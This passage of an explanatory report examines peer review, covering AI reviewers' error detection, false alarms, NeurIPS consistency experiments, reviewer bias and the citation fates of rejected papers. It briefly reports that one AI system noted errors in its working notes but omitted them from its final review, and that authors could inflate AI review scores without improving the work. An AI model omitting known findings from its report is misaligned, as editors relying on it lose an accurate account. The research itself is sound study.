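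However, an elaborate system may be unnecessary. With a shorter version of the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 alone caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, almost the same rates as Skepthical.

Alharbi's models caught fewer errors when given a paper's figures and text than when given only the text, yet they gave the paper higher scores. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures the models had not seen.

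Scoring rules also differ. Alharbi required a review to identify where an error was and what was wrong, with a quotation as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring program required a comment to quote the altered passage before a language model judged whether the explanation matched. A reviewer who described the problem correctly but quoted a different passage would get no credit. *ProReviewer* (2026), which reused 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, counted an error only if it appeared among the weaknesses in the final review. The best system caught 27% under that rule. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working notes but left them out of the review.

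The remaining differences come from the kinds of errors planted. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign or a wrong subscript. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the best systems caught at least three quarters of the mathematical errors, but some of those errors were as blatant as equations whose units made no sense. The best systems caught 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. The models in Alharbi's test never caught a sentence that reversed the direction of a trend, although one of them caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims.

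A low score is less worrying if a system misses mainly trivial errors. Teo and colleagues found, reassuringly, that detection was highest for the claims a paper depends on. But Litvak's omissions are a concern, because a missing statement about unreported measures may hide a study's most serious problem.

### False alarms

Several of these tests did not measure false alarms. Litvak counted only planted errors, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. On ten papers, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments. An editor might well prefer Claude's list, especially if most of GPT-5.5's extra comments are wrong or trivial.

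Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving the systems copies of the papers without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, and the judges ruled only three clearly false. The false-alarm rate in astrophysics was below 9% for every system except the two small open models. In machine learning, single models with the long prompt had higher rates, between 11.5% and 22.7%.

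These percentages are shares of objections, whereas the false alarm rate in the earlier example was a share of sound papers. A system could have a low percentage here and still object to every paper it reads. The original preprints may also have contained errors, so many of the objections may have been correct. The researchers excluded comments that were uncertain or open to interpretation before counting, which probably lowered the percentages.

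Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections on general issues. But Skepthical's own mathematics module produced these rulings, so an error in that module could cause a competitor's correct objection to be rejected.

Users' reactions offer a rougher check. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, and collected 690 votes on its comments, 407 positive and 283 negative. A language model that sorted the negative votes by likely cause attributed 109 to false alarms and 49 to trivial complaints. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, and they sometimes disliked comments that the language model judged correct, which accounted for 63 of the negative votes.

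Hamroun's findings concern verdicts. The four models also reviewed the published articles unaltered, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles. Another did so for all of them, so its verdict is no help in choosing between papers. The 75.6% is not a false alarm rate, because leading journals publish papers with real faults, and human reviewers often ask for major revisions before such papers appear.

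Alharbi's models had the opposite fault. Given only the text, they scored papers between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 on average, whether human reviewers had clearly rejected or clearly accepted them. The human reviewers' average scores were 3.4 for the rejected papers and 6.8 for the accepted ones.

An editor may learn more from the number of problems a model reports than from its recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues compared well-received and poorly received conference papers, using citations, awards and reviewers' scores as signs of quality. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made an average of 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones. Given one of each, it made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. These signs of quality are all imperfect, for the same reasons that citations are a poor test of an editor's judgement.

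Human reviewers also raise false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) used an AI detector on 13,803 human-written reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and confirmed by hand that some contained false or unsupported statements. It did not establish how common these statements were overall, and the *BMJ* trial's headline results are only detection rates. A higher detection rate for AI therefore does not show that its objections are valid more often than those of human reviewers.

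Human and AI reviewers do focus on different things. On 70 conference papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the comments of human reviewers and three AI systems overlapped on an average of seven paragraphs per paper. The people also raised nine concerns per paper that no AI system raised, mostly about scope, novelty or motivation, while the AI systems commented on nearly 15 paragraphs that no person mentioned. This fits the prediction that a person and an AI system will find more together than two similar reviewers, although nobody checked how many of the comments were right.

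### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error often contradicts something else in the paper. If an experimenter changes a number only in the abstract, a careful reader can find the correct one in the results. An author who has misunderstood a method, however, may be wrong in the same way throughout the paper, leaving no contradiction to find. Alharbi deliberately kept the contradictory evidence so that every error would be detectable, but this also makes the test easier than much real reviewing.

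Language models also wrote many of the planted errors, and may tend to make the kind of mistake that other language models notice. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid errors, two invalid and five ambiguous, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

Teo and colleagues also ran their system on preprints that the authors had withdrawn because of an error. It identified the stated error in only 16% of them, or 26% if similar concerns also counted. The authors withdrew one paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9", for example, and the system's review had questioned whether Lemma 9 was correct, but this did not count as an exact match. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system's designers had built it for machine learning. The system also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model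 than the one that did best on the *BMJ* papers.

Earlier tests show how quickly such results can go out of date. In FLAWS, a 2025 benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, the best model located 39% of them when it could name ten suspect passages. SPOT, also from 2025, used real errors that had led to papers being corrected or retracted. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among them. No comparable test of real errors has yet included a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5, so its 96% on the *BMJ* papers may not carry over to authors' own mistakes.

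## Sending the same paper to different reviewers

Another way to study gatekeepers is to keep the paper the same and change who judges it or what the judges know about its author. If the verdict changes, the cause is something other than the paper's content, so researchers don't need to know how good the paper is. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran two of the largest experiments of this kind, in 2014 and 2021.

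### Two committees at NeurIPS

In 2021 the organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and sent a second copy of each to a separate committee. Each committee had its own reviewers, an area chair who recommended a decision, and a senior area chair who oversaw the area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

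Two committees would often agree even if they drew lots, because the conference rejects most papers. Across the 882 papers, one set of committees accepted 206 and the other 195. If each set had picked that many at random, they would have had about 46 papers in common (206 × 195 / 882).

| | NeurIPS committees | Two lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 99 | 46 |
| Only one accepts | 203 | 310 |
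| Neither accepts | 580 | 526 |

The two committees agreed on about twice as many acceptances as lotteries would. But when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 77% for lotteries. Rejections were more consistent, and when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time. The bottom row includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed about 27% of papers.

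The 2014 experiment gave almost the same result: one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted. It covered only 166 papers, and each committee accepted just over 40. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) therefore estimates that a second committee would accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers the first accepted. The 2021 experiment gave a more precise figure. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no sign that decisions became more arbitrary.

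How often a second committee reverses an acceptance depends heavily on how many papers the conference accepts. Chairs had noted which papers could move up or down a category, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate what a stricter or more lenient conference would have done.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure for a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
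| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row covers papers that committees chose for a talk or other special attention. One set of committees chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. At that level, selection was close to random, although chairs also considered how many people a talk would interest. *Science* accepts about 6% of submissions, but these figures may not apply there because its editors screen out most manuscripts before peer review.

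After announcing the decisions, the organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers accepted every paper that either committee wanted, except four with fatal flaws, which a single committee might have let through.

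Differences of opinion could explain much of the inconsistency, even if every reviewer was careful. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each of about 6,000 scores from 2014 into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness and leniency, the shared part and the personal opinion each accounted for half of the remaining variation. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on only about 63% of accepted papers. In a survey at the 2021 conference, even co-authors who ranked their joint papers contradicted each other about a third of the time.

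The 2021 experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement. Some authors replied fully only to the committee that had given the higher scores, and for 50 papers they did not reply to the other committee at all. But only two of those papers were accepted, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

### Agreement at journals and funders

Two reviewers at a journal usually agree less than the NeurIPS committees did. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of their measures, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

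kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The biomedical reviewers whom Zuckerman and Merton cite agreed 75% of the time, against 62% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.34. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 also reached about 0.34, though each had the advantage of several reviewers. The average in the studies that Bornmann and colleagues combined was 0.17.

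For numerical ratings, they used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts. Its average was 0.34, so about two thirds of the variation came from something else. The true average is probably lower. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were mostly published when they found high agreement.

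Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference between disciplines in how much reviewers agreed. This counts against the idea that physicists accept more papers than historians partly because they agree more about standards. But the analysis included only seven results from the natural sciences, so it could easily have missed a difference. They also found no effect of hiding authors' names from reviewers, based on just three results.

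Averaging several reviews makes the outcome more stable. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), as long as the reviewers' personal opinions are independent. When a single review has a reliability of 0.34, averaging three gives 0.61, and it takes six to pass 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied grant applications at four Norwegian funders and estimated that the funders would need even more reviewers, between 8 and 14 per application.

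Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed. Most of the variation came from the application itself or from how a particular reviewer responded to it. Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most complicated applications.

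### Changing only the author's name

Some experiments change what reviewers know about the author. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, wrote a finance paper together and submitted it to a journal, whose editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports 534 reviews. Its main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation had named no author, so that the name could not affect who agreed to review.

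Among these reviewers, 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's name on the paper recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw Smith's. Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to say the data supported the conclusions, even though they could have judged this from the paper itself.

A famous name can make reviewers look more reliable even though they have learned nothing more about the research. Two reviewers picked at random from the group that saw no name would agree on whether to reject the paper about 50% of the time. Two from the group that saw Smith's name would agree 65% of the time (0.226² + 0.774²).

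Reviewers might defend relying on an author's reputation because a Nobel laureate's papers are probably better than average. But the editor can usually see the name too, and three favourable reviews that all rest on the author's reputation amount to a single piece of evidence.

The size of the effect may not generalise, because the study used only one paper and few authors are as well known as Smith. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and still agreed to review were milder, and among them the disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

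Huber and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, substituted invented names and institutions, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

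Inconsistent reviewing could explain much of this result, even though it looks like strong evidence of prejudice against unknown authors. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and a lottery with that rejection rate would turn down at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time. If the journals were as consistent as NeurIPS, the chance would be about 4%, so the invented institutions may well have mattered. Resubmitting some articles under the original names would have settled the question, but Peters and Ceci did not do this.

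Language models can also favour authors from prestigious universities, though the evidence is from an old model. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under 40 invented names and four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. When the affiliation was a little-known state university instead of Harvard or Stanford, the model's quality scores fell by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose by half a percentage point, from an average of 6.7%, which was only just statistically significant.

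These effects are much smaller than the 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua, but the two experiments are not comparable. Howell and colleagues varied universities and unknown names, not fame. The papers they tested had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and no human reviewers assessed them under the same conditions. A small bias could still matter if many journals used the same model, because it would count against the same authors every time.

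Although an author's identity is in principle easier to hide from software than from a colleague in the same field, deleting the author line may not be enough, particularly when a preprint is already online. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers even with the names removed, and the researchers had to rewrite titles and abstracts to prevent this.

### How similar AI reviews are

If AI reviewers all respond to a paper in the same way, using several of them adds little. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. An AI detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers.

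To compare reviews, they used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. The similarity of two reviews, sim, is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For a paper with *m* reviews, the first measure is:

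IntraSim = (2 / (*m*(*m* − 1))) × the sum of sim over all pairs of reviews

IntraSim is the average similarity between pairs of reviews of the same paper. If a paper has three reviews, and the pairs have similarities of 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83, its IntraSim is 0.81. A high IntraSim suggests that the authors would learn little from a second review. InterSim compares reviews of different papers, and a high value suggests that the reviewer makes much the same comments about every paper.

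| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IntraSim, 60 papers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| InterSim, 60 papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| InterSim, all ICLR reviews | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted reviews) | 0.486 |

AI reviews were more alike on both measures. The difference was much smaller among the conference reviews, probably because reviewers there used various models and instructions, while the 60-paper test used a single prompt. Some of the similarity came from stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The gap grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions that reviewers listed, so bland summaries don't fully explain it.

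These measures compare wording and topic, so they do not show whether reviewers make the same errors. Two AI reviews that ask for the same missing experiment will look alike, though both may be right, while reviews by two people can look quite different even if both overlook the same false proof. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not directly compare arguments or viewpoints.

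AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The agreement among AI reviewers is unremarkable, since the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. But suppose human and AI scores were both noisy measurements of the same underlying quality, with independent errors, and single human reviews had the reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found. The correlation between human and AI scores should then be about √(0.49 × 0.34), or 0.41. The actual 0.15 suggests that the models respond to something in the papers that people ignore or value differently, although an estimate from 60 papers could be well off.

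That shared factor could be a bias towards a certain style of paper, or it could be real errors that people overlook, since the best models catch many more planted errors than people do. Models whose judgments correlate can still reach different verdicts, because a correlation doesn't reflect how severe each model is overall. Hamroun's four models differed enormously in how often they recommended major revision or rejection.

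Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predict acceptance better than AI scores do. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weak evidence that people judge papers better, because the human scores helped determine which papers got in. Baumann and colleagues also found that authors could raise AI scores without improving the science, which is more worrying for a conference that wants to rely on those scores.

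### When agreement is a good sign

Suppose two reviewers each give the right verdict on 80% of papers. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every paper but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement gives the editor less information.

Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that committees that accepted papers according to how many references they list would be perfectly consistent but would choose badly. If gatekeepers make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no one kind of paper is rejected everywhere. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who considered too much agreement a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike.

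Hesselberg and colleagues accept that different perspectives are useful, but object that a funding decision loses legitimacy if another plausible set of reviewers would have reversed it. Both points are reasonable, because the first is mainly about what reviewers notice and the second is about the decision. Variation among reviewers may help an editor, but it doesn't help an author whose career depends on which three people happened to read a paper.

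Having the same reviewer judge a paper again months later would help separate noise from expertise, because a difference in expertise can't explain a changed verdict. Repeating a review is difficult with people, who remember papers, but easy with a language model. When reviewers disagree, someone can check the objections that only one of them raised. If most are correct, the disagreement was useful. The comments from NeurIPS chairs are a weak substitute for this check, since the chairs were judging their own committees' decisions and both sides responded for only 18 papers.

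Measuring shared blindness requires a record of which known errors each reviewer missed. If one reviewer misses 40% of errors and another misses 30%, both should miss about 12% of them if their misses are independent. A figure of 25% would mean that they tend to miss the same ones. Litvak's test suggests that AI systems do this, because eleven of them all missed the same seven errors. Comparing the criticisms in AI reviews, as researchers have done for papers from *Nature*-family journals, is a better test of shared blindness than comparing their wording, but reviews may share criticisms because those criticisms are correct. The *BMJ* papers would be useful for comparing missed errors, since hundreds of people and 15 language models have now looked for errors planted in them.

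## What became of rejected papers

When a journal rejects a manuscript, the authors usually send it elsewhere, so researchers can track it and count citations to the published version. If gatekeepers choose well, the papers they accept should be cited more than the ones they reject. Few such studies exist, mainly because journals rarely show outsiders what they rejected.

### Three medical journals

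In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), and other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones.

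On average, the editors and reviewers chose well. Accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after peer review received more than desk-rejected ones. Papers that reviewers scored lower also tended to receive fewer citations, but this evidence comes from only 89 rejected and 40 accepted papers, as Clancy points out in *What does peer review know*. The correlation was weak among the rejected papers and could have been chance among the accepted ones.

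The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review. This led Siler and colleagues to worry that peer review is poorly suited to recognising the most influential research.

The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, so they were probably not much better than chance at spotting such papers, but this doesn't show that they were worse. A lottery that accepted 62 of the roughly 800 papers eventually published would miss all of the top 14 about a third of the time. If the journals had been three times as likely to accept one of these papers as a typical one, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time. Stopping the count at 14 also makes the record look as bad as possible, because the journals accepted the fifteenth paper. The 12 desk rejections don't suggest that editors singled out exceptional work for rejection either. Of the 946 rejected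 manuscripts, 722 were desk-rejected by at least one journal, and at that rate about 11 of any 14 would be.

The mistakes mostly cost time. Clancy notes that every highly cited paper found another journal within 500 days of its first submission.

### Right on average, wrong about the best

Gatekeepers can choose well on average and still reject most of the best papers, because outstanding papers are rare. If a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 20 are outstanding, and accepts 15% of the outstanding ones and 6% of the rest, it rejects 17 of the 20 outstanding papers.

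| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Other | 59 | 921 | 980 |
| Share outstanding | 4.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

An accepted paper is more than twice as likely to be outstanding as a rejected one, yet the journal has rejected 17 of the 20 outstanding papers.

Caution can produce the same pattern. In its summary of the study, EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) says that a strategy that raises the average quality of what a journal publishes may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. Suppose a conventional paper reliably collects 30 citations, while an unusual one has a 5% chance of collecting 300 and otherwise collects 5. The unusual paper's average is about 20, so an editor who wants the highest average will always choose the conventional paper. Every paper with 300 citations will come from the rejected pile, even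 though the editor has judged the odds perfectly. The next section covers the separate question of whether reviewers also undervalue new ideas.

Editors may not have been looking for citations. Replying to Siler and colleagues in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), executive editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that the journal's research editors choose papers for reasons such as their potential effect on clinical practice and the breadth of their interest. She also wrote that editors routinely make this choice themselves, so it is misleading to blame peer reviewers for the 12 desk rejections. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) adds that highly technical papers tend to receive fewer citations even when their scientific value is greater.

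Still, editors are poor at forecasting citations. In *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten *BMJ* editors to predict how many citations manuscripts that had been through peer review would receive. The editors chose among four categories: no citations, fewer than the *BMJ* average, about average, or more. They were right for between 31% and 54% of manuscripts, and kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27. About 57% of the published papers fell below the *BMJ* average, perhaps including a few with no citations, so an editor who always guessed "fewer than average" would probably have been right more often than most of the ten.

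Manuscripts that the *BMJ* accepted had a median of 12 citations, compared with 5 for those it rejected. The editors may have recognised qualities that lead to citations without being able to predict the number, or publication in the *BMJ* may have brought the accepted papers more readers.

### How much does the journal itself add?

If publishing in a famous journal multiplied a paper's citations by 2.4, that alone would explain the difference between 12 and 5 citations. Researchers have found several ways to account for this effect.

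One way to exclude the effect of a journal's name on citations is to look only at papers it rejected. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists often post drafts long before publication, which makes rejected papers easier to trace. Clancy reports that among the rejected papers, those with better reviews collected more citations. Better reviews also went with a higher chance of being among the most cited 2%. Card and DellaVigna's model allows for the possibilities that publication directly affects citations and that citations differ systematically from quality. The large sample makes this stronger evidence than Siler and colleagues' that reviewers can recognise influential work.

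Another way is to compare a rejected paper with other papers in the journal that finally published it. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers gained 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in that journal. The shortfall was smaller for papers that had moved further down the impact-factor rankings. The journal's prestige cannot explain the difference, because the papers being compared appeared in the same journal.

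Publishing in a higher-ranking journal does not guarantee more citations either. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Articles the journal published averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected manuscripts published elsewhere averaged 13.7. Of the many rejected manuscripts that went to journals with a higher impact factor, only 38% received more citations than the simulation journal's articles from the same year.

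Two further problems make rejected papers look better than they were when the editor saw them, so the comparisons probably understate how well gatekeepers chose. Some rejected papers never appear anywhere. Of the manuscripts that Siler and colleagues followed, 189 were either lost or changed beyond recognition, and these probably included a disproportionate share of the weakest. Authors may also improve a rejected paper before sending it elsewhere, sometimes by following the advice of the reviewers who turned it down.

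Citations measure use, and a paper can attract them because its method is convenient, its topic is fashionable or its conclusion is wrong and others want to dispute it. Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study in which Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no statistically significant link between reviewers' scores and later citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. None of the reviews they read explicitly discussed a paper's citation prospects, and only about 6% of negative comments concerned the choice of topic. Most comments gave a general impression, judged the soundness of the argument or raised a specific criticism. These reviewers may have been good at catching errors, which later citations don't measure.

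Citations can reveal a double standard in peer review, but only if they reflect quality equally well for women and men. Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2019), in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral*, found that papers by women collected about 25% more citations than similar papers by men. Under that assumption, reviewers must have been asking more of women. Editors were also 6 percentage points less likely to invite women to revise and resubmit than they would have been if they were maximising citations, largely because they followed the reviewers. But the comparison accounts only for characteristics the researchers could observe, so a difference in topics, for example, could explain some of the gap.

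### Health grants

Reviewers of grant applications have a harder task, because they see a plan and not the results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and counted the papers, citations and patents that followed. They looked only at funded projects because money itself helps researchers produce results.

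Better scores were associated with more of all three, even among applicants with similar careers and publication records, so reviewers were adding information that the agency could not have learned from a CV. The advantage was modest. Clancy reports that applications with the best scores were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1%.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds worse ones. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score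 only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Grants with scores of 2 or better were more productive than the rest, but Fang and colleagues could not distinguish the productivity of grants with scores between 3 and 20. They suggested that the NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities.

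The results of the two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. Ten points therefore meant about 96 fewer, a large difference when half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations. But citations varied so much between grants that the score was a poor predictor for any one of them. An agency that makes thousands of awards can benefit from such a weak signal, but a researcher who loses to a rival with a slightly better score has good reason to call the decision arbitrary.

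Part of the disagreement is statistical. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's method, which is less sensitive to a few grants with enormous citation counts, though he thinks both analyses show that scores are not very informative. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award. Newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations, because funding had become more competitive and citations per paper had risen, and this could make reviewers look more perceptive than they were.

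None of this shows what would have become of the rejected applications, because most rejected projects never go ahead as planned. A rare exception came in 2009, when an economic stimulus gave the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. In a study by Park, Lee and Kim that Clancy describes, normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than the stimulus projects. They also had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects. The reviewers had ranked the two groups correctly, but the agency would ordinarily have turned down projects that produced a good deal of influential research.

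### Where most rejections happen

The studies of reviewers' scores leave out most rejected manuscripts, because editors reject them without sending them to reviewers. The University of Vermont reports that editors screened out about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to its sister journal *Science Advances*. *Science Advances* accepted around 10.5% of submissions overall, according to CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*.

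LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues used a mediation analysis in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* to explain why some groups of authors fare better at the two journals. This method estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate step. They attributed the links between acceptance and an author's institution, country, topic and team size mainly to the editor's influence. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be accepted as those with five or fewer. One of the researchers, Aaron Clauset, is a deputy editor at *Science Advances*.

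Outsiders cannot tell from the public dataset which rejections were mistakes, because it omits the details they would need to identify a manuscript and look up its later citations. One finding suggests favouritism. According to the University of Vermont, authors from elite institutions got past the editors more easily but then received more rejections at peer review. If their rejection rate was higher, and not just the number of rejections, editors were probably holding them to a lower standard.

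Editors' personal research interests seem to have relatively little effect on what leading biomedical journals publish. *How Important Is Editorial Gatekeeping* (Krieger, Myers and Stern, 2025) compared three explanations for what these journals publish: each journal's stated mission, the general supply of and demand for research on a topic, and editors' preference for work like their own. The first two explained the vast majority of the variation. Editors' preferences had a statistically significant but much smaller effect, even at its upper bound, and small changes to an editorial board made no meaningful difference to content in the short run.

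This weakens the idea that editors mainly promote their own specialities, but editors could still fail in other ways. An editor can choose a poor paper over a good one on the same topic without changing the mix of topics. A prejudice that every editor shares would also be hard to detect by comparing editors. Krieger and colleagues say they cannot rule out persistent or widespread obstacles to publication.

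### Can language models predict a paper's influence?

AI could in principle be tested the same way as the editors, by having it forecast a manuscript's influence and later comparing the forecast with the paper's actual influence. Most comparisons so far have used a substitute for that influence. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which four language models judged 1,220 papers from 110 economics journals. The models' ratings generally matched the ranking of the journals that had published the papers. But the rank of a paper's journal mostly reflects editors' decisions, so this result shows that the models agree with human gatekeepers, not whether either group was right. Tests of how well AI scores predict conference acceptance have the same limitation.

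A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied *Science*, came closer. They had language models compare AI conference papers in pairs. According to Reinstein and colleagues, this identified highly cited papers significantly better than the traditional method of rating each paper individually. It also showed some signs of favouring established research institutions. Such a bias could even improve the forecasts, because readers may cite papers from well-known institutions more, but an editor who relied on the forecasts would then be favouring papers from famous institutions.

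The more basic problem is that a model's training data may include later articles that cite a paper, so its answer can draw on the paper's known influence as well as its content. Suppose a model can pick the more influential of two papers 60% of the time from their content alone, but its training data contain the outcome for 30% of the pairs and it always gets those right. It will score 72% on the test (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6), but only 60% on new manuscripts.

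Hindsight about a paper's subject could help a model judge the paper even if the paper was not in its training data. The training data of a 2021 model would reflect how important coronavirus research became soon after 2018, which no editor could have known in 2018.

Researchers can't fairly test today's models against the *BMJ* editors on the manuscripts whose citations those editors tried to predict, because nearly all of those papers were in print by the end of 2019 and may be in the models' training data. Testing models on articles newer than their training data helps, though less in economics, where a draft may have circulated for years before the journal published it.

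Reinstein and colleagues planned a cleaner comparison. They first had GPT-5 Pro assess 59 papers that human experts had already evaluated for The Unjournal, an organisation that pays for public reviews of research. In the next phase, the model would assess papers before the human evaluations were published, so it could not have read those evaluations. The Unjournal's evaluators also predict what tier of journal will publish a paper. Human and AI predictions can both be checked against the outcome, although that outcome again depends on what editors decide.

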